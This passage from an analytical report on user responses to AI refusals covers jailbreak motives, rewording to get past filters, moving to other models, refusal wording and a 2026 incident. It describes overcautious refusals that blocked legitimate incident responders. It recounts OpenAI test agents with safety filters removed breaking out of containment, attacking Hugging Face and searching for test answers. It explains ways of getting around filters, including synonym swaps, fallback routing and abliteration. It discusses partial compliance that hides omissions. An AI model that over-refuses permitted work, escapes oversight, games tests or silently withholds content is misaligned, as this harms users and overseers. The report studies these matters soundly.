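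The best figures on motives come from a survey of British adults in mid-2024. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 834 with a recorded answer about refusals, 42% had been refused at least once, and about two-thirds of those had tried to get the chatbot to produce what it had refused.

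The survey's two-thirds is far more than the about 9% of refusals in the logs that led to a retry or a jailbreak attempt with text. The figures are compatible because the survey asked whether a person had *ever* tried, while the logs record what happened after each refusal within one conversation.

The 231 people who had tried could give more than one reason:

- 129 wanted to explore what the chatbot could do and where its boundaries were.
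- 121 did it for entertainment.
- 120 wanted specific information.

At least 100 of them gave more than one of the three reasons, so a person can be testing limits and want the answer at the same time.

Grosse and Ebert call all of this jailbreaking, and report that over a quarter of regular users do it. But their question covers more than jailbreaking, since it would include someone who politely explained what they had meant. One participant wrote that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book with a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert don't report how many of the 120 people who wanted information were in a similar position, or how many wanted something the chatbot was right to withhold.

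In the weeks after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). The interviewees included research scientists, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Many said that curiosity or play was a major motive, and some hoped to make the models safer. They borrowed each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. Most cared more about getting past the block than about what the model then wrote. A clearer explanation of the rules would probably not have stopped them, and might have given them a better target.

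None of the 28 interviewees described a wish to do harm. But Inie and colleagues had looked for people who discussed their attempts openly online, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The survey has the same problem, even though it was anonymous. These methods are therefore worst at finding the people blocks are meant to stop, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of their share of retries or jailbreak attempts.

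The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that many people who try to get past a block are curious, amused or convinced that the model has misunderstood them. A company that treats every retry as an attack will therefore misjudge many of its users, though nobody yet knows how many.

### Whether mistaken blocks teach people to disguise requests

If a harmless request gets through only after a user rewords it, the user has a reason to disguise the next one from the start. If many users learned to do this, ordinary requests would come to resemble evasions, and filters would be less able to distinguish the two. There is good evidence for parts of this account, but not for its central claim.

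People with legitimate aims do disguise requests. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks and logged their prompts. DALL-E 3's moderation rejected 401 of their 2,092 image prompts (19%). One artist, who wanted a picture of Oedipus and the Sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau, submitted the same prompt three times because the system rejected the first two. Others used artistic allusions to disguise what they wanted. One found by trial and error that the system rejected some words for her subject but accepted a synonym, which she then used to make the political image she wanted.

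The artists used 325 prompts more than once, and these account for 1,499 of the 2,092 attempts. Some of this repetition is unrelated to blocks, since people often rerun an image prompt to see another version.

The artists are an imperfect example of ordinary users learning to evade blocks, however. According to Taylor and colleagues, most of them seemed mainly interested in auditing the models or trying to break them, and the weekly workshops encouraged them to compare notes. Some might have used the same tricks even if the system had never rejected anything.

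Users also share these tricks with each other. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) examined 254 comments on videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some commenters found the moderation inconsistent or opaque, and others shared ways of rewording prompts to get past the filter. Many also criticised each other for misusing real people's images, so willingness to evade a filter did not mean indifference to harm. A newcomer could learn these methods from the comments without ever having been wrongly blocked.

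Companies' own rules make it hard to tell a legitimate rewording from an evasion. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study led by Lan Gao at the University of Chicago, examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools, all of which forbid users to get around the system's restrictions. Yet one of them, the image generator DreamStudio, tells people whose pictures come out blurred that they "can always try again with a different prompt". A user who follows that advice until a picture appears is doing much the same thing as one who is probing the filter.

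Users can also adapt to a filter by settling for permitted tasks, without disguising their requests. One of the artists whom Taylor and colleagues studied decided in the fourth week to stop fighting the models and use them for the office work they were good at.

The claim that false positives train ordinary users to disguise their requests is therefore still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to follow people after a mistaken block and compare their later requests with those of similar people who got an answer. The WildChat log might allow this, because it records which conversations came from the same internet address. Kireyev's method already finds users whom a model refused partly by chance, but it follows them only as far as their next message. Extending it to the opening message of their next conversation would show whether a chance refusal makes people more likely to begin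 with a disguised request.

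## Moving to another model

A user who can't get past a block can take the request to another model, and most users already use more than one. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. In the previous month, 85.7% had used ChatGPT and 77.4% had used Google's Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Fewer, about 43%, named different main assistants for different kinds of task.

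Zou doesn't report how many of these people had moved because of a refusal, and people use several models for many other reasons. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), people described drafting with one model and polishing with another, saving on subscription fees, and checking one model's claims against a second. One participant preferred to stay with one model and "grill the model" until its work was good enough.

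### When moving is worth the trouble

Whether a block makes someone move depends on how good the alternatives are, what moving costs, and how often the blocks come. Suppose an answer from a user's present model is worth 10 points, and an answer from a rival that never blocks is worth 8. If the present model blocks a share *r* of the user's requests, its average value is 10(1 − *r*). Ignoring the cost of moving, the two models are equally good when

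10(1 − *r*) = 8, so *r* = 20%.

A user who is blocked once in 100 requests therefore has little reason to leave for good. But on the blocked request, the user gets nothing from the present model and would get 8 points from the rival, so sending that one request to the rival is worthwhile whenever the trouble of doing so is less than 8 points. On this reasoning, users should take single blocked requests elsewhere far more often than they leave for good.

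The block rate at which leaving altogether becomes worthwhile drops quickly as rivals improve. If the rival's answers were worth 9.5 points, a block rate of 5% would be enough. Most people are blocked less often than that, but someone who analyses malicious software all day may be blocked much more often.

A chat user can usually move one request by pasting it into another app. Moving for good is harder because the old assistant stores the user's past conversations, preferences and files. For developers who build apps on another company's model, Kireyev points out that switching providers changes the model's abilities, style, speed and price as well as its refusals.

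Switching models is especially easy on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Lisk (2026), a student paper, used weekly OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate which models customers treat as substitutes. It divides the models into open ones and proprietary ones, whose makers keep the model files private and sell access. Customers substituted one model for another much more readily within each group than between groups.

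Lisk's estimates give reason to doubt that users whom Claude refuses will normally go to an open model. They may be more likely to try ChatGPT or Gemini. But the estimates describe demand in general, and a refusal might move people from closed to open models when a change in price would not.

### Open models and risky requests

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied how differences in refusals affect competition between AI models. They used votes from the comparison website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to fit a discrete choice model, which estimates how much each feature of an option affects people's chances of choosing it. The model covers both whether users send a safe or a risky prompt and which reply they prefer, given that either AI model may refuse.

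They found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but also refused more. This left room for weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. A rule that made every model refuse the same things could therefore shift more of the market to the leading proprietary models.

In an invented example with one model of each kind, users send 800 safe requests and 200 risky ones. The proprietary model wins 90% of the safe requests but only 30% of the risky ones, because it refuses many of them. Under uniform rules, both models would refuse equally often, and the proprietary model would win 90% of the risky requests too.

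| Requests | Proprietary model wins | Open model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 800 safe | 720 | 80 |
| 200 risky, each model with its own rules | 60 | 140 |
| 200 risky, uniform rules | 180 | 20 |

The proprietary model has 78% of the market under separate rules and 90% under uniform rules, and the open model has the rest. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, which gives 0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66 under separate rules and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 under uniform rules.

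Kireyev and Vitorino describe a trade-off between safety and concentration, but they don't conclude that lax rules are good. They use their model to find the policies that give the least concentration for a given level of safety.

Their data show what people prefer without the usual obstacles to switching models. LMArena visitors see both replies at once, so they don't have to find the second model, pay for it or leave their saved conversations behind. They also don't choose which two models reply. The "market shares" are therefore shares of choices on a comparison site, and they don't measure how many people open another app after ChatGPT refuses a request.

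The votes do show that users would be strongly tempted to switch models, since ethical refusals rarely won. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, also found that the penalty for refusing was notably smaller when an AI model judged the replies instead of a person. A company that used AI judges to compare its models with a rival's could therefore underestimate how much its refusals put users off.

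The quality gap may also have changed since Kireyev and Vitorino wrote. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps, and cost roughly half as much to run. An open model that good can attract users for safe requests too, so its use depends less on other models' refusals.

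### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, switched models during a security emergency in July 2026. An intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent that carried out many thousands of actions.

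The agent turned out to come from OpenAI. According to *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could turn security weaknesses into working attacks. It had switched off their safety filters for the test, and the models broke out of their closed environment. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

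Hugging Face wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. The agents had to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code, and traces of the system that controlled the attack.

Hugging Face first sent this material to leading models through their providers' paid services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. It said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its disclosure doesn't name the providers, but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and Fable "largely refused". These blocks were false positives, but they were harder to avoid than the block on "hello!" because the text contained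 attack code.

Hugging Face then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says the AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. This compares the agents with the usual way of investigating, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have been faster or better. *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion piece from Cisco's security research group, Talos, says the change of model delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how long.

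Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials the log referred to, on Hugging Face's own systems. Using a hosted model would have meant sending that material to another company. This would have been a good reason to use a local model even if no provider had blocked anything.

Hugging Face is an unusual customer because its business involves open-weight models, and it had the staff and machines to switch at short notice. It also has a commercial interest in people using open-weight models. Its disclosure says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but its co-founder Clement Delangue went further in a post on X, saying that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026).

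The disclosure also contrasts the blocked defender with an attacker "bound by no usage policy". The attacker did operate without its maker's filters, but OpenAI had removed them itself; the attacker hadn't avoided them by moving to an open model. The case is therefore good evidence that blocks can send a defender elsewhere, but provides little evidence about where blocked attackers go.

### How security companies work around blocks

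Other security companies have started to plan for blocks. TechTarget reports that vendors are building products that can send a request to a second model if the first refuses it, and that some are running open-weight models themselves. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a coalition of 15 vendors, has proposed a common design that keeps a customer's security data separate from the AI model, so that a vendor can easily replace the model.

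Paul Giorgi, a vice president at the security company ExtraHop, described a test in which his team asked AI agents to investigate whether someone was exploiting a known Windows weakness. Many models refused when the request named the weakness and asked for signs of an attack. The team then reworded the request for the same investigation, describing a server making connections it had no reason to make and listing the steps to follow. Most models completed the investigation when asked this way, but one major model refused every version of the request.

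Giorgi's test shows why a second model can help, and why it may not. Many models in the test reacted to the name of the weakness. Because models often react to the same warning signs, a request that one model blocks is more likely than average to be blocked by the next. If two models each blocked 10% of requests independently, both would block only 1%, but shared warning signs make that overlap larger.

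A vendor might want to use several models even if none of them ever refused a request. When Palo Alto Networks tested models on complex systems, no model found more than 40% of the security weaknesses, and the major models' findings overlapped little.

Cisco Talos describes several ways to arrange an alternative, each with its own costs:

- **Running a model privately.** The organisation controls the model and its safeguards. But getting the specialised chips can take months, the initial cost is high, and most security teams lack the staff to run them.
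- **Renting capacity.** A provider runs the customer's chosen model without adding its own refusals. Dedicated machines are often scarce, however, and shared ones may come with the filters the customer wanted to avoid.
- **Adding a fallback.** A program watches for refusals from the main model and sends those requests to a smaller model that the organisation controls. The two models may interpret the same request differently.
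- **Sharing a model.** Companies in one industry jointly pay for a model and agree on its rules. Talos calls this option speculative, and notes that everyone might need the model at once during an attack on the whole industry.

People disagree about how much it costs to run a capable model. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller company could do the same without expensive servers. Another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of investigation.

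An automatic fallback would also hide the move from the company whose model refused. The customer keeps paying and still sends that model most requests, so the company's subscription figures show no loss. The user might not notice the block either.

### Whether the new model is less safe

A user who switches to another hosted model still faces a company's filters, though these may block different requests, and the new company can also suspend the user's account. An open-weight model running on the user's own machine has no filters unless the user adds them, and there is no account to suspend. Users can also modify such a model to refuse less, for example through "abliteration", which removes its safety training.

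Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this combination helps attackers look for unknown security weaknesses or run long romance and investment scams without any AI company seeing their requests. In a CyberScoop podcast, David Slater of the security company Armadin says Chinese models have closed the gap in areas including "willingness", a model's readiness to help with offensive hacking.

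However, the makers of open-weight models do sometimes limit or delay access. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security weaknesses, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed the downloadable files because of the cybersecurity risk. The files were due about two weeks after launch, so defenders get only a short head start.

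Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unlike a filter on the maker's servers, which isn't included in the downloaded files, this removal still limits the model when users run it on their own machines. Someone with suitable data could train the model on the missing material, but that takes more work than switching off a filter. The omission could also frustrate a defender who moved to the model for help responding to an attack.

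A local model can be the safer choice for the user's own data. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. Judging by their choices, they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, and $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Someone who runs a model locally doesn't have to rely on a company's promise of privacy, but they have to keep the machine secure, which was a serious problem for Hugging Face in the week of the intrusion.

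Moving to another model can therefore protect a user's privacy but harm public safety. Hugging Face's move protected its privacy, and there is no sign that it endangered anyone, but a criminal could get the same unfiltered model just as easily.

### The dispute over blocking security work

Critics argue that the current blocks mainly restrict people who follow the rules. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told reporters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Uren (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that deciding who may use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, matters less if attackers can soon download a comparable model.

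There is some evidence that attackers use open models. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This finding doesn't show whether the attackers had first tried a hosted model and been blocked. Cisco Talos makes the stronger claim that state-backed hackers moved to self-hosted models after being banned by AI companies, but it cites no source and gives no numbers.

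Blocks can still prevent harm even if some attackers move to another model. If a share *s* of blocked attackers switch successfully, and the new model lets them do a fraction *q* of the harm they could have done with the old one, then *s* × *q* of the harm remains. If 70% switch and can do 80% as much harm with the new model, 56% of the harm remains and the block prevents 44%. If both figures are 95%, the block prevents only about 10%.

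The dispute is largely about these two numbers. Better open models raise *q*, and easier ways to run them raise *s*. The blog Educated Guesswork calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and says that sophisticated users can turn to open models. A block may still be a real obstacle for less skilled attackers. Many criminals also face the difficulties that Talos lists for defenders, such as finding chips and people who can run them.

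Attackers' behavior suggests that hosted models are still useful to them. AsiaOne reports that in recent attacks, hackers tricked AI models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work. The hackers would have had less reason to do this if an open model had worked equally well. These attacks also show why a company can't lift a block for everyone who claims to be a defender.

Even if switching models took attackers and defenders the same time and effort, it would hurt defenders more. An attacker who plans for months can spend a week setting up a new model, but a defender who is first blocked during an attack may have only hours. Hugging Face therefore advises companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. For organisations that can afford to do this, it would reduce the harm blocks do to defenders without making hosted models more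 available to attackers.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, favors giving users different levels of access over removing the safeguards. This could let defenders keep using the better-known hosted models while the blocks stay in place for everyone else, but defenders also have to be admitted quickly. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, five days after Hugging Face published what it learned with GLM-5.2.

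## How the wording of a refusal changes reactions to it

People rate a refusal somewhat higher if it gives a reason, and they rate a reply much higher if it offers some information on the subject and doesn't mention declining. Most of the evidence comes from rating experiments, which show which wording people like. Only one comparison, from chat logs, directly addresses whether wording changes what people do, and it is inconclusive.

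### Five replies to one request

*Let Them Down Easy!* compared five kinds of chatbot reply in an experiment. One of the requests asked for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. The user wanted either to help a relative who had deleted family messages by accident or to expose another person's private conversations, but the chatbot received the same question in both cases. The examples below are illustrations that fit the study's definitions.

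| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that, because recovered messages could expose someone's private conversations." |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how to recover messages, but I can suggest ways to back up a phone." |
| Partial compliance | "Deleted messages sometimes survive for a while. Whether anyone can recover them depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed." |
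| Full compliance | "Look in the messaging app's recently deleted folder. If they aren't there, check for a backup from before the deletion, and copy any newer data before you restore it." |

The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots and saw two ready-made questions with each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. A short description gave participants a motive for asking each question, harmless for one question in each pair and harmful for the other. Some participants got full answers to their harmless questions and one of the other four replies to their harmful ones, while the rest got the reverse. GPT-4o wrote every reply in advance.

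After each reply, participants scored it on several scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages, calculated from the study's regression results:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use again | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
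| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 2.72 |

Adding a reason to a bare refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points. Partial compliance raised it by 2.0.

The study's main finding is that partial compliance more than halves the negative perceptions that a bare refusal adds relative to a full answer. A bare refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11, which is 61% less. The total frustration score was about a third lower with partial compliance (3.41) than with a bare refusal (5.15).

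Participants' motives had almost no effect on their ratings overall. The paper's regression doesn't support its claim that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than people with a harmless one. The paper bases this claim on the terms that combine a harmful motive with each kind of reply. Another term lowers satisfaction by 0.80 points whenever the reply didn't suit the motive, including for every refusal of a harmless request. With all the terms added, participants with a harmless motive were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a bare refusal than those with a harmful motive, and about 0.6 points less satisfied with a refusal that gave a reason. Partial compliance scored the same in both groups. The table may therefore understate how much legitimate users dislike a bare refusal.

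However, the participants were playing roles, so someone who imagined needing a relative's messages lost nothing when the chatbot refused, and the researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles. The questions were also very mild. Others in the set asked how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and refusing to answer either looks absurd. People probably dislike refusals of plainly dangerous requests less than the experiment suggests.

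In Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, refusals on ethical grounds won 11% of their comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as potentially harmful, and 7% when it had not. They did best on prompts about hate or illegal activity, where they won 15% to 17%. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts the tool hadn't flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusing fewer of these requests might please users more than any change in wording.

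### What models do, and what their training rewards

*Let Them Down Easy!* also tested how nine language models reply when left to choose. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and are now more than a year old. Each received 485 requests in three versions: with no stated motive, with a harmless one and with a harmful one. OpenAI's GPT-4 models gave bare refusals most often, while Claude tended to redirect. Partial compliance was the least common way of declining, and was rarest when the user stated a harmful motive.

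The researchers suspected that training was partly responsible. During training, a reward model scores a language model's replies, and the language model learns to write replies that score well. The researchers tested five reward models, plus GPT-4o as a sixth judge, on the same requests with all five kinds of reply. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the ways of declining. When the user's motive was harmful, several of the judges ranked a bare refusal first.

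The paper's conclusion that reward models undervalue partial compliance follows only if users' ratings are the right standard. A bare refusal may be the better reply to someone who has announced a plan to blackmail a relative. The six reward models' rankings also differed. Two ranked full compliance highest on the more harmful-looking requests regardless of motive, which is hard to defend on safety grounds. The study also doesn't show that any of the nine language models was trained with any of these six reward models, so its explanation of why partial compliance is rare remains a conjecture.

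### When a reason helps

In an earlier experiment with about 105 people, participants also responded better to informative refusals than to brief ones (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024, *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot*). According to a summary by Nahar and colleagues, they found the brief ones more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Nahar and colleagues then examined whether giving a reason still helps when refusals become frequent. They divided their 599 participants into five groups. Among the 18 replies, one group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. Every refusal said that the system was unable to answer. In two of the four groups that saw refusals, the message also said that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

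| | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. The smaller gain when they were frequent was not statistically significant.

People may lose patience with a system that often can't answer, whatever it says, or they may get tired of the same excuse. The experiment used only two stock reasons, so participants who saw two refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each twice. Reasons specific to the question might have kept their effect. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and a company would respond to the first by refusing less often and to the second by writing less repetitive messages.

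Even when giving a reason helped most, it did little to close the gap in ratings between refusals and answers. Answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals on average, although half of the answers were false. Even the false answers alone scored higher than the refusals. People who had seen the system refuse did not rate its other answers as more accurate.

These refusals all concerned missing knowledge, not safety. "I couldn't find enough information" describes a limit of the system, while "that could hurt someone" implies something about the request and perhaps about the person who made it. A safety refusal also withholds something the system could have supplied. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike going without an answer, but it can't show how they react to a safety reason or how quickly they tire of one.

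Pasch found that longer ethical refusals also did better in Chatbot Arena votes, with an increase of one standard deviation in length raising the chance of winning by 9 percentage points. Closer similarity to the user's prompt, a rough sign that the refusal addressed the request, added 1.6 points. Length made no clear difference to how often technical refusals won, in which the model says it lacks the ability or information.

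Length is a crude measure of wording, though. A long refusal may include an explanation, an alternative or some of the help the user wanted, and the analysis doesn't separate these. Some of the gain might come from the partial help, in which case adding more apologies would achieve little.

### Moral judgement in refusals

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, which places the fault with the request. Another 6% cited the system's rules, which places the responsibility with the company. The rest gave no reason (23%) or cited a lack of ability (1%).

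OpenAI and Anthropic models have also largely stopped apologising when they refuse. Models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 4% or fewer for those from early 2026. The older refusals were not neutral, even with an apology. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tended to open apologetically and then raise the moral stakes by telling users what is "important" and "not appropriate".

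Even sympathetic wording can contain a judgement. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused a request for advice on injuring someone with a knife, then urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues point out that this advice implies that the request is a sign of illness, and might provoke the user to argue. That implication would also be wrong if the user were a novelist or making a bad joke.

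Neither study tested how users react. All 200 prompts in the study of 16 models came from material already classed as unsafe, so its percentages may not apply to refusals of harmless requests. Disapproval may be fitting when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but it is hardest to justify in a false positive, where the user has done nothing wrong.

In Chatbot Arena votes, ethical refusals beat ordinary replies 4% of the time, and technical refusals did so 13% of the time. Pasch suggests that users find ethical refusals patronising, but the competing replies probably differed too, which could explain some of the gap. When a model declines a risky request on ethical grounds, the other reply may supply exactly what the user wanted, whereas a model that says it can't look up today's gold price may be competing with an old or invented figure.

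Replies that raise an ethical concern and then attempt the task anyway, such as a warning about gambling followed by a betting formula, provide a better test. After adjusting for the models involved, reply length and how closely the reply matched the prompt, such a warning lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 7 points, while an ethical refusal lowered it by about 37. Replies that warned of a technical limit and then attempted the task lost about 10 points, so moral content doesn't appear to make a warning less popular. People seem to dislike ethical refusals mostly because they don't get an answer. Moralising may still matter more to a person who feels accused than to a visitor comparing two anonymous models.

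Reactions to tone also vary from person to person. For *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o refuse ordinary requests from 22 creative writers, such as outlining a plot or polishing a paragraph, and then interviewed the writers. Each refusal stated that an AI lacks the human experience the task needs and that asking one was inappropriate, then suggested three things to do instead. The tone was standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical, and some refusals began by asking why the writer wanted help.

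The writers generally wanted an explanation and an alternative, but disagreed about almost everything else. Those who saw AI as a tool preferred a factual explanation, and one called the argument about inappropriateness "scolding". Another writer, who wanted the AI to be a collaborator, found the same kind of argument "caring". A few liked personal criticism because it made them want to prove the AI wrong. The opening question helped some writers work out what they wanted, but others had no motive they could put into words.

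Timing also affected how writers reacted. Several were open to a refusal that sent them back to their own experience for ideas, but one said a refusal would spoil the enjoyment if they already knew what they wanted to write. A chatbot would normally grant these requests, and the researchers were exploring whether refusing them could make writers less dependent on AI. People who need an answer for work or safety may be much less receptive. Still, the disagreements suggest that an average rating can hide strong reactions in both directions, and that a joke or a personal remark is riskier in a block message than a plain factual reason.

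### Whether partial compliance is honest

Partial compliance may score well because it contains some information, or because it includes no notice that anything is missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* can't separate the two explanations because its replies varied both at once.

| | Admits leaving something out | Doesn't admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives general information on the subject asked about | Not tested | Partial compliance |
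| Gives no such information | Bare refusal, refusal with a reason | Not tested |

Redirection comes closest to the untested combination in the top row because it openly declines and offers information. But that information is about a different, safer subject, so redirection's low score doesn't show that people dislike being told something was left out.

Many participants probably took the partial replies for ordinary answers that happened to be vague. The instructions for generating these replies had ruled out any mention of refusing or of limits. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants rated partial compliance only 1.3 points below a full answer, while they rated a refusal with a reason 3.4 points below.

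They also rated partial compliance at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason (4.41 against 4.25, a difference small enough to be chance), even though only the refusal disclosed that something was being withheld and why. The survey asked how transparent the reply *seemed*, and people couldn't mark a reply down for an omission they hadn't noticed, so the score is not evidence that partial compliance is honest.

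There is a case for giving a partial answer, since every sentence in it can be true and it avoids implicitly accusing the user. The researchers note that people use similar tactics with each other to be polite. If you ask a colleague about their salary and they talk about the industry in general, you understand that they would rather not say.

A chatbot's user is less likely than a person in conversation to recognize a vague answer as a polite refusal, because language models often give vague answers even when they are trying their best. Someone trying to recover a relative's messages might read that success "depends on the phone" and conclude that the messages are gone. An open refusal would have annoyed them, but they would have known to explain their purpose, appeal or look elsewhere. Partial compliance hides the need for those steps, much as secretly weakening an answer does.

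Every answer leaves something out, so omission alone isn't dishonest. But a reply becomes misleading when it deliberately omits what the user asked for and presents the rest as a complete attempt. A sentence such as "This is a general overview, and I've left out the steps for particular phones" could prevent this. The modest penalty for ethical warnings on Chatbot Arena is a reason to hope that such a sentence would reduce satisfaction only slightly. However, the replies with those warnings still attempted the task, so the votes don't show how people would judge a reply that withheld something and said so.

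OpenAI's safe-completions policy, which Yuan and colleagues describe, sounds similar to partial compliance but is defined differently. It aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe, which doesn't settle whether the reply should mention what it leaves out. Both of the earlier examples follow the policy, though the broad overview of car thieves' methods could leave out the usable detail without telling the user, while GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question mentioned the omission.

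Recent models often refuse openly and still offer real help. In the replies that Li and colleagues collected, 90% of refusals were explicit and 39% supplied substantive alternative information, so at least 29% did both. The prompts were plainly harmful, which is where the reason to withhold help is strongest. Companies therefore don't have to choose between a refusal that offers nothing else and an answer that leaves things out without saying so.

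### From ratings to behavior

The only behavioral clue about wording comes from the WildChat log. Kireyev split refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo at their median length and estimated how the short and long ones affected the share of users who sent another message. Short refusals reduced that share by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Both reductions were statistically significant, and the smaller drop after long refusals is consistent with the ratings and votes.

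The difference might not be due to the wording, because the model determined the length of each refusal. It may have given one-line refusals to blatant requests and longer explanations for borderline ones, and people who make blatant requests may react differently to being refused. Kireyev's method makes refused users comparable with users who got an answer, but it doesn't make users who got short refusals comparable with those who got long ones. Some of the long refusals may also have included useful help. The 7-point gap between the halves could also be noise, because the estimate for all of this model's refusals has a margin of error of about 6 points, and estimates from half the data are normally less certain.

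Short refusals by GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to make people press send again. Frustration can make one person leave and another try harder, so a company can't use a frustration score to predict which will happen.

Studies differ on whether refusals make people less willing to use a chatbot again. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a bare refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again from 5.49 to 2.51. Nahar and colleagues asked participants 13 questions after all 18 replies, covering the system's warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and whether they intended to use it. The average across these questions did not differ significantly between the five groups, even between people who had seen no refusals and people who had seen four.

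Several things could explain the contrast. A person who has just read a refusal has little else to judge the chatbot by, while someone who has seen 18 replies can weigh the refusals against the answers. The system that never refused also gave nine false answers, compared with seven from the one that refused most, which may have offset some of the annoyance at refusals. Intended use was only one of the 13 questions, so a small change in it could disappear in the average. The one exception to the overall result was among people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the systems that did.

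The ratings are a reasonable guide to which refusals will annoy people most in the moment, but a poor guide to how many people will stop using the service. They also don't show what people will do about the refused request. A good reason for the refusal might satisfy someone enough to stop asking. It might also tell them what to change, which would help a legitimate user clarify the request and an attacker disguise it. Li and colleagues say the reason might affect whether people revise their behavior, distrust the model or simply rephrase, but they did not test this.

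Partial compliance is even harder to judge from ratings. If users don't notice that details were left out, a company will see satisfied users and few complaints, whether the general information met their needs or they gave up on finding the rest. Others might ask follow-up questions to get the missing details, and the company could mistake these questions for enthusiasm.

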